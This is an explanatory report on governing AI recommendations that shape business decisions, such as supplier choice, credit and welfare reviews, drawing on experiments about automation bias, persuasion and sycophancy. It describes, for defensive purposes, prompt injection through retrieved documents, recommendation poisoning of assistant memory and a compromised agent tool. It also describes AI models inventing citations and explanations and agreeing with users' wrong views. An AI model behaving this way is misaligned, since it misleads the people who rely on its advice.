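# Security governance of AI recommendations that influence business decisions

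## What is an AI recommendation, and why do controls on AI actions miss it?

An AI recommendation is an output of an AI system that proposes, ranks, scores or forecasts something to inform a decision, and that takes effect only if someone adopts it. Examples include a bank's credit score, a ranked list of job applicants, a sales forecast, and the advice a manager gets from ChatGPT or Copilot. ChatGPT and Copilot are general-purpose assistants, meaning that people use them for many tasks and nobody built or validated them for one particular decision. In each of these examples, a person reads the output and decides whether to act on it, for instance by making a loan or hiring an applicant.

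Security governance of such recommendations means protecting the integrity of the advice, so that neither an error nor an outsider distorts it unnoticed, and keeping it traceable to the model, instructions and sources behind it. It also means naming a decision owner (the person with authority to adopt or reject the recommendation, who answers for the result) and reviewing the advice before anyone acts on it. Much current security guidance for AI is written for systems that act. Splitting a business decision into its stages helps show why that guidance transfers badly to recommendations.

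### One supplier choice in four stages

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) separates prediction, recommendation, decision and execution. In its credit example, a model that scores an applicant differs in law and in risk from an agent (an AI system that takes actions through software tools) that declines the application and writes the refusal to the file. The scheme is the paper's own synthesis, not a standard, but it is useful because it attaches a different responsibility to each stage.

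A hypothetical pump manufacturer needs a new bearing supplier and has three bids. A forecasting model estimates how often each bidder will deliver late: 4% of the time for Arden, 7% for Brandt and 11% for Corvo. These estimates are the prediction, which needs to be accurate and, when it concerns people, fair. If Arden turns out to deliver late 20% of the time, the model's owner and the firm that deployed it have to explain the error.

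An assistant then combines these estimates with the bids and some company files, and drafts a memo proposing Arden. Checking a recommendation means examining its grounds. Darapaneni and colleagues ask whether it rests on an attribute the system is not allowed to use, an instruction from an untrusted source, or a document that does not support it. The memo can fail this test even if all three estimates are right, for instance by citing a quality certificate that covers a different factory. Whoever owns the system and set its objective is accountable for such a failure.

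The purchasing manager reads the memo and picks Arden. At the decision stage, we ask whether she used her judgement or accepted the advice by reflex, and whether she could in fact have refused it. She is accountable for this, along with whoever gave her the authority. Finally, the purchasing software issues the contract. At the execution stage, we ask the questions security teams know best, which are whether the software had permission to issue the contract and whether the firm can undo it.

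The stages are harder to separate in real cases. In the *SCHUFA* judgment, for example, the EU's Court of Justice treated a credit score as the decision itself where the lender relied on it decisively. But in the bearings case the stages are distinct, so we can ask which stage each security control applies to.

### Where the usual controls sit

The middle column of the table summarizes the account by Darapaneni and colleagues. The right column combines their instruments with the controls that security agencies recommend for agents.

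| Stage | What has to hold | Controls that attach to it |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | Accuracy, fairness, valid proxies | Validation, error rates by group, model documentation |
| Recommendation | Sound grounds: permitted attributes, trusted instructions, documents that support the conclusion | Records of sources and instructions, limits on which documents the system may retrieve |
| Decision | Judgement, and real freedom to refuse | Decision record, design of the review, approval gate |
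| Execution | Authority and reversibility | Permissions, identity checks, sandboxes, spending limits, transaction logs, rollback |

AI that acts on its own gets most of the attention. In May 2026, six cyber security agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom issued the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). It distinguishes generative AI, whose output is "intended for human use or action", from agents, which act without waiting for a person, and its guidance is for agents. The first risk it discusses is privilege. GovTech Review's *ASD urges care in the adoption of agentic AI for cyber defence* lists the Australian agency's recommended measures, including human approval for high-impact actions, comprehensive logging, isolation of agents and validation of third-party tools. Most of these measures take effect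 when an action is about to happen.

In one of the agencies' scenarios, a firm lets an agent manage purchasing approvals and gives it broad access to finance systems, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow, gains the agent's privileges, changes contracts and approves payments. The audit logs look legitimate because every action ran under a trusted identity. Tighter permissions would have prevented most of the damage.

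Suppose the memo in the bearings example favours Arden because of a false document. Even if the firm removed all the assistant's permissions, including access to payments, contracts and email, the contract would still go to the wrong supplier. The transaction log would also be accurate, because a manager with authority to sign did sign, within her spending limit. For agents, Darapaneni and colleagues put the main safeguard at the tool call, where a check compares each requested action with the requesting agent's authority. An assistant that only advises never makes such a call, but its output can still influence the decision when someone reads it.

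Even an approval gate, which holds back an action until a person approves it, does not test why they approved. If the approver's main source is the recommendation itself, the gate mostly records that the recommendation persuaded them. OWASP (2025), a foundation that publishes widely used lists of software security risks, includes this problem in its top ten for agentic applications. The list is mainly about AI that takes actions, but one entry, human-agent trust exploitation, covers confident, polished explanations that led operators to approve harmful actions. PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI09*, a glossary page from a security vendor, explains that the human performs the "final, audited action" and the system's part in it disappears from the forensic record. A vendor has an interest in making this sound alarming, but any log that starts at the transaction will leave out the recommendation that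 preceded it.

The agencies' advice to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks also has a side effect they may not have intended. A firm that complies will keep agents away from its largest contracts and may well use an assistant there instead, reasoning that an assistant can only advise.

### How the advice comes about

Most newer forms of advice come from a language model, a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment of a word from everything in its input. The text a user types is the prompt, but the model usually receives more than the prompt. Darapaneni and colleagues trace one request through the whole process, using the example of an imagined assistant at an Indian insurer.

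A claims officer asks whether a home policy covers water damage from a burst geyser (a water heater) and what the status of claim 4471 is. The software converts the question into a list of numbers that encodes its meaning, and uses this list to search policy wordings and claims notes. It ranks the passages it finds, called the retrieved documents, and joins the best ones to the officer's question, the earlier conversation and the firm's standing instructions. The model receives all of this as one continuous sequence, in which nothing reliably separates documents from instructions. This matters a great deal when outsiders can write some of the documents, because the model may follow instructions they put there.

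The model then generates an answer, and the officer writes "not covered" on the file. The generated text is now a business record, and somebody's claim depends on it. The exchange also leaves traces in the conversation history, in logs, and in a cache that the system may use to answer the next officer who asks something similar. An assistant's stored memory is whatever it keeps and reuses in later conversations. Darapaneni and colleagues remark that most organisations have no retention rule for this memory because nobody decided to store it.

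### Forms of recommendation, and how they shape a choice

A score attaches a number to one case, such as an applicant's credit risk. A ranking puts many cases in order, and a forecast estimates a future quantity, such as next quarter's demand. A drafted memo, which language models have made easy to produce, gives a conclusion and reasons in the house style. A suggested next step proposes an action, such as sending a loan account to collection.

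These forms differ in how much they give a reviewer to check. A bare score gives very little. A memo seems to give much more, which can make it harder to doubt, but it may be no better supported than a score because its stated reasons need not be what produced its conclusion. PointGuard AI lists fabricated explanations among the common patterns of trust exploitation.

An AI recommendation can steer a decision without containing a false statement. Its most basic influence is over which options appear. If the manager had asked the assistant for a shortlist of two, it would have dropped Corvo, and the manager might never have learned that Corvo was the only bidder with a second factory. Framing can also influence the decision. "Late 4% of the time" and "late about twice a month" can describe the same supplier but give different impressions.

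Omissions from the advice are harder to notice because they leave the reader nothing to question. The insurer's ranking step favours recent, well-written documents in widely used languages, so a circular in Telugu ranks below one in English. An officer who reads a fluent answer cannot tell that the Telugu circular existed.

An AI recommendation can also influence a decision by becoming the default. People can accept the top line of a ranking, or a field the software has already filled in, without justifying it, while choosing something else takes time and perhaps an explanation to their boss. In TechTarget's *AI ethical red flags businesses must avoid*, Adnan Masood, chief AI architect at the consultancy UST, describes this in hiring: "A model produces a neat ranking, and people start treating it like fact." Kunal Tangri of Farsight AI adds that a system presented as decision support can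 become the de facto decision-maker once people stop challenging it. These are practitioners' impressions rather than measurements, but they fit what psychologists call automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's output with too little checking.

### How much business use is there?

*The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey that the consultancy McKinsey ran in May and June 2026, with 1,719 respondents in 97 countries. About 89% said that their organisation regularly uses AI in at least one business function. Among organisations using AI, 44% had begun scaling it across the enterprise, up from 38% a year earlier. Chatbots were the most widely scaled tool, at 47% of respondents, compared with about two in ten for AI agents. Tools whose output a person reads have therefore spread considerably further than tools that act, although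 the 47% includes chatbots used for tasks that inform no decision, such as tidying up an email.

Half of the respondents who use AI in their own work said it helps them make better decisions. This is the closest the survey comes to the subject, and I would not rely on it.

The McKinsey survey is weak evidence that AI improves decisions, because respondents were grading their own decisions, and 654 of the 1,490 were C-level executives. The share of respondents who attribute any effect on operating profit to AI stayed flat at 37%, which neither supports nor refutes the claim. The survey shows that a great many firms are exposed to AI recommendations, but McKinsey published no figures for how often people followed them, how often they determined the decision, or how often they were wrong.

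### Have firms not always relied on advisers?

Much of this problem is familiar. Analysts, consultants and spreadsheets have long shaped decisions without executing anything, and firms coped. A consultant can be mistaken, have an interest in the outcome, or leave out an option that would have embarrassed the client, and the person who signs has often read only the summary. Old remedies, such as getting a second opinion or asking to see the workings, remain useful when the advice comes from AI.

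AI recommendations differ from a consultant's partly in scale. In an illustrative case by Darapaneni and colleagues, one person reviews about 300 proposals a day from a loan-servicing agent, which leaves about 96 seconds for each over an eight-hour day without breaks. No consultant produces that many, so the client's capacity to read the proposals is rarely the limiting factor.

People who share an AI assistant can also share its mistakes. If a hundred buyers each rely on a different analyst, their mistakes will differ and some will cancel out. If they all use the same assistant, they can all receive the same mistake on the same day. The wording may vary between answers, but a bad source document or a skew in the model remains. A wrong spreadsheet formula can likewise repeat an error down a whole column, but a colleague can inspect the formula, and it does not change overnight because a provider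 updated its model.

For security, the most important difference between an AI's recommendation and a consultant's is who can influence the inputs. Suppliers have always tried to mislead consultants, but a competent consultant who reads "recommend this company" in a brochure will not mistake it for an instruction from the client, whereas a language model may. Some outsiders now try to exploit this through recommendation poisoning, Microsoft's name for planting false facts or instructions in an assistant's memory so that it favours a company or source.

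Finally, a negligent consultant can be sued, and a licensed professional can lose their licence. A model faces neither penalty, so the client has only the remedies, if any, in its contract with the vendor. *AI decision-making* (Bonderud, 2025) quotes a 1979 IBM training manual's rule that a computer "must never make a management decision" because it can never be held accountable. The rule covers only decisions, so a firm could follow it by having a person sign every contract, yet still choose every supplier by accepting the first name on a model's list.

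## How strongly do AI recommendations sway the people who review them?

A manager's approval of an AI recommendation is a safeguard only if she would have rejected a bad one. Automation bias, the tendency to check a system's output too little, makes her more likely to follow wrong advice and can lead her to miss problems the system did not flag. The opposite error, algorithm aversion, is rejecting or discounting a system's advice without good reason, for instance after a single mistake that the reviewer would have forgiven in a colleague.

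Both terms imply a judgement about how good the advice was. A buyer who accepts 95 of 100 recommendations may be careless, or may have a system that is right 95 times in 100, so a high acceptance rate doesn't show automation bias on its own. Experimenters address this by using tasks where they know the right answer, or by changing something that should make no difference, such as whether they label the advice as coming from a person or an AI.

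### Measuring how far someone moves

When the advice is a number, researchers often calculate the weight of advice, which is the share of the distance between a person's first estimate and the advice that the person moves after seeing it:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a manager expects a factory refit to cost 2.0 million, an AI assistant advises 3.0 million, and she settles on 2.7 million. The weight of advice is (2.7 − 2.0) / (3.0 − 2.0) = 0.7, which means she moved 70% of the way from her first estimate to the assistant's. A value of 0 means she ignored the advice, and 1 means she adopted it. The value is negative if she moves away from the advice, and undefined if the advice matches her first estimate.

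The measure doesn't show whether she was right to change her estimate. The change cut her error from 0.9 million to 0.2 million if the refit really costs 2.9 million, but raised it from 0.1 million to 0.6 million if the refit costs 2.1 million. The formula also needs an estimate made before she saw the advice. In ordinary business use nobody records one, because the manager usually reads the assistant's memo first.

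### Executives and AI advice

In a Harvard Business Review experiment, over 300 managers and executives looked at a recent chart of Nvidia's share price and privately forecast the price one month ahead. The researchers then randomly assigned them to discuss the question in small groups or to consult ChatGPT without talking to anyone, and everyone forecast again. Çelebi (2025), in *AI made executives worse at stock picking*, reports that the ChatGPT group raised its forecasts by about $5.11 on average, while the discussion groups lowered theirs by about $2.20. A month later, the ChatGPT users' revised forecasts proved less accurate than their first ones, while the discussion groups' forecasts had improved. ChatGPT users also became more likely to give forecasts with decimals, which the researchers treated as a sign of overconfidence.

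Random assignment makes this fairly good evidence that consulting ChatGPT and consulting colleagues pushed executives in different directions. The result on accuracy is weaker because it rests on one share, which the researchers chose for its steep rise. If the price had kept climbing fast enough, the optimistic group would have been more accurate. The ChatGPT model also had no live market data. Nobody in the experiment reconsidered alone, or used ChatGPT and then talked to colleagues, so we can't separate the effect of the AI from the effect of having no one to disagree with.

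Each of those executives held their own conversation with ChatGPT, so they didn't all get the same advice. Philip Meissner and Christoph Keding gave 140 senior US executives identical AI input on a hypothetical decision about whether to invest in a new technology, and how much. According to the trade publication CIO Dive, the executives still made quite different choices. The researchers sorted them into sceptics, who prefer to keep control and don't follow the AI, interactors, who weigh its input against their own view, and delegators, who hand over the choice to reduce the risk they feel they are taking. (A firm that penalises people for ignoring AI advice would presumably create more delegators.)

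The investment decision had no correct answer, so we can't tell from the study which executives chose well. The study is still a reason to distrust averages. An average weight of advice of 0.5 could mean that every manager moves halfway toward the recommendation, or that half the managers adopt every recommendation and the other half ignore them all. Firms with these two patterns would need different controls, because in the second kind of firm, a false recommendation passes unchanged whenever it reaches a manager who adopts them all.

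### Do reviewers catch a wrong score?

Share prices are hard for anyone to forecast, so it is more worrying if people leave a mistake in place when the evidence against it is on the same page. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) tested this with 1,339 teachers in Greece. Each teacher saw one student exercise with five answers, a list marking each answer as correct or incorrect, and a score of 5 out of 10. Some teachers read that a colleague had given this score, and others that an AI grading system had.

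The researchers also varied the student's work. The 5 was too harsh for work with four correct answers, where the fair score was 8, and too lenient for work with one, where the fair score was 2. Teachers then gave their own score, and the researchers measured how far it was from the fair one.

When the score was too harsh and labeled as a colleague's, teachers ended up 1.39 points away from the fair score on average. The AI label increased this gap by about 0.30 points, or 22%. When the score was too lenient, the average gap was 1.93 points with the human label and 1.81 with the AI label, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The estimate for lenient scores is imprecise, and its margin of error includes an effect as large as the one for harsh scores. However, the label's effect did differ between harsh and lenient scores in a model that combined both cases.

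I think the most important result is that teachers left much of the error in place under either label. The score was 3 points off, and even with the marked answers in front of them, teachers removed only about half of the error when the score was too harsh and less than 40% when it was too lenient. Most of the harm seems to have come from seeing a number first, and the AI label made this worse in one direction. Teachers may have left some of the remaining gap deliberately, since they told the researchers that they consider illness and family circumstances when they grade.

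The paper's explanation, that teachers left the harsh AI grader's score alone because they credited it with competence and responsibility, has weaker support than the main result. Teachers answered the questions about competence after giving their own score, and they rated human graders as more able than the algorithm in both the harsh and the lenient case. The extra deference to harsh AI scores appeared among teachers who were under 51, had postgraduate degrees, taught humanities or felt confident with technology. The estimates for some of these groups overlap with those for their counterparts, so a firm shouldn't choose reviewers on this basis. But it also shouldn't assume that its most enthusiastic AI users will be its best reviewers.

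No student's grade depended on the answers, and each teacher reviewed one exercise. Real reviewers face ambiguity and time pressure, which could make them rely on the AI more or think harder. Still, a harsh score is similar to a business system's recommendation to turn down a good applicant. Such errors are hard to discover afterwards, because a bank seldom learns that someone it refused would have repaid the loan.

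### Does good advice make people accept bad advice later?

The teachers had no past experience with the AI grader. An AI assistant at work may have been right many times before it is wrong, and that record could make a manager less careful. The AEA RCT Registry's *An Experimental Study of AI Decision Support and Human Judgment* (2026) describes a trial of this question by Kjetil Veen Rønning of the University of Stavanger, with participants who have at least a year of leadership responsibility.

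Half of the participants get helpful AI advice on two cases, and the other half do both without help. In the first case, participants value a warehouse whose seller hints at $5.2 million, when comparable sales suggest $4.44 million. In the second, they estimate how likely it is that a job candidate who passed a test is in the top 1%. The answer is only about 16%, because 95% of top candidates pass the test but so do 5% of everyone else.

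Everyone then decides what to do about a software project that has already cost $90 million and faces a better, cheaper competitor. After giving a first answer, they all read the same misleading advice to spend another $10 million on a commercial launch that is forecast to lose money. This advice is laid out like the good advice, including a line headed "Bias risk". That line warns against a real bias in the first two cases, but in the third it warns that stopping would be loss aversion, which encourages people to keep funding a failing project.

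The trial has no published results, though the registry's November 6, 2026 update lists it as completed with 102 eligible leaders (53 who had received the earlier advice and 49 who had not). Rønning had aimed for at least 200, and a trial half that size could miss a modest effect. Under the terms set in advance in the registration, a null result would count as insufficient evidence rather than proof that no effect exists.

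### Explanations can increase compliance without improving decisions

An obvious way to reduce careless acceptance is to include an explanation with each AI recommendation. A team led by Jacqueline Lane and Léonard Boussioux tested this with MIT Solve, which runs competitions for ventures that address social problems. According to the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, 72 experts and 156 community screeners judged 48 entries. Some worked alone, some saw an AI recommendation to pass or fail each entry, and others saw the recommendation with a written explanation.

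*The Narrative AI Advantage?*, an early version of a paper by Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025), found that screeners who saw GPT-4's recommendations were 9 percentage points more likely to fail an entry. On subjective criteria, they followed explained recommendations 12 percentage points more often than unexplained ones. A later version, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, attributes this to how persuasive the explanations were and how consistent across criteria. Screeners seem to have treated a coherent story as a sign that the recommendation was right.

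The additional compliance did not improve decisions. Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, quotes the paper's finding that explanations led screeners to follow recommendations to reject in particular, "substantially increasing false negatives", meaning entries that screeners rejected but an independent expert panel thought should advance. The researchers believe that screeners read the explanation instead of checking the entry, and so made fewer "productive overrides", or correct refusals of bad advice.

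The *Oversight Paradox* abstract reports that both groups with AI help did better than people working alone, but in the version of the paper that Wright quotes, only the unexplained recommendations improved decisions. In both versions, recommendations without explanations helped, and adding explanations increased compliance but not quality. The study measured quality against a panel's opinion, and nobody yet knows which ventures would have succeeded.

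So a firm shouldn't count a well-written rationale as a control. In the bearings example, the claim that Arden holds a suitable quality certificate makes the memo more convincing whether or not it is true. With the certificate itself, the manager could see which factory it covers. The MIT Solve experiment tested persuasive text, so its result may not apply to explanations that point to something the reader can check.

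### How far does persuasion in conversation carry over?

A manager who doubts a memo can ask the assistant follow-up questions, and the assistant can argue back. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, measured how persuasive AI is, using 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the main experiments, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI, and rated it again. Nobody told them whether their partner was a person or an AI.

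The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, with paid preparation time and cash bonuses. They moved opinions by 8.3 points more than a chat about an unrelated topic did, and AI moved opinions by a further 4.6 points. Eight hours of coaching with the AI that had outperformed them narrowed the gap but did not close it. When the researchers limited the AI to messages of about 50 words at human typing speed, its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared.

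The AI's advantage seems to come from how many claims it made. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation without the limit and about 12 with it. Across the human and AI conditions, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were also poor at noticing falsehoods, as the share of inaccurate claims barely correlated (0.05) with their sense that their partner had made things up.

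These effect sizes shouldn't be applied to business advice. The researchers instructed the AI to persuade, whereas a buyer who asks an assistant to compare three bids hasn't given it a side to argue, though an outsider may try to give it one. The participants were paid survey-takers with little at stake, and they discussed policies that have no single right answer, but a buyer can look up a supplier's delivery record. The AI's advantage over human persuaders was also somewhat smaller among people who knew more about the issue (5.4 points) than among those who knew less (7.0 points). In a separate experiment, AI raised more money for charity than professional canvassers did, but each participant had only £1 to give.

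The effect of many claims at once is the finding most likely to carry over from conversations to documents. A language model can produce a six-page case for Arden as easily as a paragraph, and a busy reader can't check every sentence. This is an inference that Hackenburg and colleagues did not test.

Business decisions may be more exposed than political opinions because they can become binding before the AI's effect fades. When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. A manager who signs a three-year contract an hour after the conversation commits the firm while the effect is near its strongest, whereas a voter has time to drift back to an earlier view before an election.

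### People also resist advice, sometimes for bad reasons

In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc report three experiments with between 605 and 1,345 participants each. People rejected algorithmic advice when other evidence contradicted it, which counts against blanket deference. However, they selectively followed advice that matched ethnic stereotypes. Reviewers who are willing to override a system may therefore still reject the wrong recommendations and keep the discriminatory ones.

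Experts can also give an AI's predictions too little weight. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with professional radiologists in which AI predictions did not improve performance on average, but background information about the patient did. The radiologists underweighted the predictions and treated them as independent of their own judgments, even though both could rest on similar information.

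*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) reports an online fact-checking experiment in which people responded too little to AI predictions, but also made less effort when the AI was confident. In an interview with the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, one of the researchers explains that people could respond too little because they underestimate the AI's accuracy or because they overestimate the quality of their own information. Overconfidence in their own information explained most of the weak response.

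This helps explain why the radiologists' results differ from those of the teachers and the executives. People who feel sure of their own reading may discount good advice, while people with little information or time may adopt bad advice. A firm can have both problems in the same department, and telling everyone to be more sceptical of AI would make the first one worse.

### Deference is only as good as the model

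If a manager's errors and a model's errors are independent and average out to zero, a short calculation gives the weight of advice that minimises her expected squared error:

best weight = (manager's typical error)² / [(manager's typical error)² + (model's typical error)²]

Suppose the manager in the refit example is typically off by 0.4 million. If the model is typically off by 0.2 million, the best weight on its estimate is 0.16 / (0.16 + 0.04) = 0.8, so she moved too little when she went 0.7 of the way towards it. If the model is typically off by 0.8 million, the best weight is 0.2, and the same move was far too large.

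The radiologists' mistake about independence matters here too. When the manager's and the model's errors tend to go in the same direction, her estimate adds less. With a correlation of 0.5 and typical errors of 0.4 million for her and 0.2 million for the model, the best weight on the model's figure rises to 1, so she should adopt that figure unchanged.

For yes-or-no recommendations, what matters is how many errors a reviewer catches and how many sound recommendations the reviewer spoils. Imagine a reviewer who catches half of the wrong recommendations and mistakenly overturns 5% of the right ones. If every override of a wrong recommendation leads to the right decision, this reviewer has the following effect:

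| Model is right | Decisions right if everyone accepts | Decisions right after review |
|---|---|---|
| 70% of the time | 70% | 81.5% |
| 90% of the time | 90% | 90.5% |
| 95% of the time | 95% | 92.8% |
| 99% of the time | 99% | 94.6% |

The same reviewer improves results a lot when the model is weak, but makes them worse once the model is more than about 91% accurate. A firm with a good model may still have reason to review its recommendations, because the table counts all errors equally, and one disastrous contract can cost more than many slightly worse choices. The percentages also describe only ordinary errors. A model that is right 99% of the time on honest documents may be wrong every time on documents written to deceive it, and security review exists largely to catch those.

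Whether people decide better with AI than without it depends on the AI's accuracy, so results from older models may not apply to newer ones. The MIT Solve recommendations came from GPT-4, and the share-price experiment used a version of ChatGPT without current market data. A newer assistant that looks up the news might have improved the executives' forecasts, or helped the screeners with the entries that GPT-4 misjudged.

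Results about how people react to a given piece of advice should last longer. The Greek experiment needed no AI system, because the researchers chose an incorrect score themselves and changed only its label. A better model wouldn't stop that number from influencing people, although familiarity with AI may change how they react to the label.

Better models might make reviewers worse at catching errors. Someone who checks 20 recommendations a week from a model with a 1% error rate will see one mistake every five weeks on average. That reviewer gets little practice at spotting mistakes and has good reason to expect the next recommendation to be fine.

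### Which review designs help?

A system can flag a decision that needs care without recommending what to decide. Poulidis, Ge and colleagues tested this with about 300 chess players from 55 countries, 36 of whom held master titles. In some games, players saw the best move at critical moments. In other games they saw only a warning that the moment was critical, and in others they had no help.

Players did better with either kind of help than with none. Showing them the best move improved that move the most, but they then made more mistakes and took longer on the moves that followed. The warning improved the immediate move less but led to stronger play afterwards. Expert players got over 70% of the benefit of direct advice from warnings alone, while weaker players needed more explicit help.

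Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions*, also study chess and find another problem with direct advice. A move's value is its immediate benefit plus the value of the position it leads to. A strong program values that position as if it would play the rest of the game itself. If a weaker player has to continue instead, the program's best move can leave them worse off than a simpler move would. Similarly, an assistant might recommend a contract with complicated penalties and price adjustments that would suit an expert negotiator but not the manager it is advising, who has no time to enforce them.

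In purchasing, a "look here" signal might be a note that the supplier Arden's certificate names an unfamiliar factory, rather than a recommendation to pick or drop Arden. The reviewer still has to investigate. But business systems are less reliable than chess programs at spotting critical moments, so a reviewer who learns to examine only flagged cases may miss problems the system fails to flag.

*Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports experiments in which participants classified samples with help from a biased AI, and concludes that warnings reduce how far people adopt the AI's bias. In one experiment, 93% of warned participants later said they had noticed errors, compared with 81.6% of unwarned participants, though the two groups gave similar estimates of how often the AI was wrong (24.4% and 20.5%). Participants who accepted more of the biased advice also tended to rate the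 AI as more helpful, so a firm can't judge how well its review works by asking reviewers whether the tool is useful.

Reviewers could also write down their own answer before seeing the recommendation. The weight of advice is calculated from this first estimate, so recording it makes the AI's influence measurable. However, this step may not be enough to protect the decision. The executives in the Nvidia experiment all made a private forecast first, and those who consulted ChatGPT still ended up less accurate.

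A firm can also be selective about when to show AI predictions. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky propose a method for choosing which cases to automate and which to give to a person with AI help, which accounts for reviewers making less effort when they see a confident prediction. A firm that wants a person to decide every case could still apply part of this idea by withholding predictions that would mostly discourage the reviewer from looking. To identify those cases, the firm would need data on its own reviewers, for example from planting known errors among real recommendations.

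Discussion with colleagues improved the Nvidia forecasts. Both the forecasting study and Meissner and Keding recommend combining AI advice with team decisions, which is sensible, but neither study tested the combination. It might work less well than discussion alone, because managers who have all consulted the same assistant may repeat its mistake and take their agreement as confirmation.

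## How can a recommendation be wrong when nobody has attacked the system?

In several of those experiments, the researchers supplied the wrong advice to measure who noticed. At work, an AI recommendation can go wrong without anyone intending it or tampering with the system. It can rest on evidence that doesn't exist, repeat what the user already thinks, reflect a preference unrelated to the firm, or serve a target the firm doesn't share. The system that checks the recommendation can make the same mistake.

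### Evidence that doesn't exist

A language model writes footnotes the way it writes everything else, by predicting likely text. Because citations follow a strict pattern of author, title, publisher, year and page, a model that lacks one of these details can make up a plausible one and produce a citation that looks exactly like a real one.

In December 2024, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired the consulting firm Deloitte to review the Targeted Compliance Framework, the rules and software behind welfare penalties for jobseekers. The department wanted independent assurance that the system worked as intended. Deloitte's 237-page final report, dated 4 July 2025, recommended improvements. Fortune (2025) reported that Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at Sydney University, told the media the report was "full of fabricated references".

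On 22 August a journalist sent the department a list of errors in Deloitte's report. The department later released the list along with its letters to Deloitte (Department of Employment and Workplace Relations, 2025). The report attributed two books to the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford and cited one of them on five different pages. She confirmed that neither exists, though she had written a book on the rule of law and blog posts with similar titles. An article under Carolyn Adams's name, with volume and page numbers, also appeared not to exist. A fourth reference gave the wrong title for a real article by Terry Carney. According to the journalist, Deloitte used that article to justify design principles for a modular system, when it argues against "excessive restricted conditionality" in welfare. The report also contained a made-up quotation from a federal court judgment, according to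 Fortune.

Deloitte explained the errors in a letter that the Department of Finance (2025) released. Shortly before delivery, Deloitte's staff used ChatGPT and the firm's own assistant, MyAssist, to shorten a summary of a court case and to "complete and format citations". They checked the output and corrected some errors, but not all. The ChatGPT-based tool that the client had agreed to, for analysing the framework's computer code, wasn't the source. By Deloitte's account, AI damaged the evidence for the recommendations but didn't write them. A firm could easily class the summarising and citation work as clerical and leave it out of its rules on AI advice.

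Deloitte told the Department of Finance that it had informed its client, the employment department, of the cause. The employment department replied that Deloitte had never mentioned generative AI as the cause, and that Deloitte had acknowledged breaching its own policy on telling clients about AI use. The department demanded back the final instalment of A$97,587.11. CFO Dive reports that a department spokesperson confirmed a refund of over A$97,000, about 22% of the contract's original value of roughly A$440,000. In October, Deloitte (2025) apologised and accepted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed".

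A corrected version of the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025) appeared on 3 October, after a review under Deloitte's chief risk officer. The report's web page lists further corrections on 3 February 2026, so the first round probably missed some errors.

Deloitte said the errors didn't affect its findings or recommendations. Rudge hesitated to call the whole report illegitimate because its conclusions agree with other evidence, according to Graphic Online's *Deloitte to pay money back after using AI to write $440,000 report*. But the department had paid for assurance, and false citations weaken it even if every recommendation is right.

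Readers of the July report could see tidy footnotes and might have noticed that one unfamiliar book kept coming up. A library search would have exposed the missing books within minutes. The Carney reference is harder to catch because the author, journal and issue are all real. A reviewer has to open the article to find out that it doesn't support the point.

### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with the user even when this makes its answers less accurate. Researchers often trace it to training on human ratings, because people may give higher ratings to answers that match their own views.

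The purchasing manager in the bearings example could ask her assistant, "Which of these three bids should we accept?" or "We think Arden is the best choice. What do you think?" Both questions concern the same bids, so a change in the answer would come from her wording.

In *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*, Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026) measured how a user's stated opinion affects accuracy, using 14 models and about 42,000 factual questions. With no opinion in the prompt, the models answered about 57% of the questions correctly. When the user introduced a wrong opinion with "we think", accuracy fell to 28%. The next most damaging wording attributed the wrong answer to an unnamed expert, which reduced accuracy by 16 percentage points. It made almost no difference whether the user claimed expertise or said the answer was for a very important project. A manager therefore can't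 count on getting a more independent answer by stressing how much the decision matters.

All 14 models were open-weight (anyone can download them), and some were very small. Larger models adopted wrong opinions less often. The test also used questions with one verifiable answer, whereas a purchasing manager may know things about Arden that aren't in the bids, so some deference to her could be reasonable. But if the model defers to her and she treats its reply as a second opinion, she counts her own view twice.

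*Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (Ozturk Birim, Marozzo and Kazancoglu, 2026) gave flawed management instructions to four newer commercial models: GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek 3.2 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet. Some of the models challenged the flawed assumptions, while others tended to comply.

Asking a plain question seems to reduce sycophancy. *SWAY* (2026) cites controlled experiments that found substantially more sycophancy when users made statements than when they asked questions. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026) cites a similar finding, that sycophancy is higher for statements than for questions and highest when users express conviction.

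A user's view may affect the answer even when it isn't in the question. *The Price of Agreement* (2026) reports that in financial tasks, models lost little accuracy when a user disputed a correct answer, but much more when the models had personal context about the user that pointed to a wrong one. An assistant that stores what a manager said last month may therefore give a slanted answer to a neutral question today.

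Agreeable answers don't always lead to worse decisions. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) asked people which way they were leaning on a problem, such as how to allocate a portfolio, before they made a final choice. AI advice significantly reduced polarisation in 10 of 30 tasks and increased it in only one. A flattering reply can still mention something the person had overlooked. The paper raises the objection that these aren't the decisions people worry about. A manager defending a plan in front of her boss may also be less willing to change her mind.

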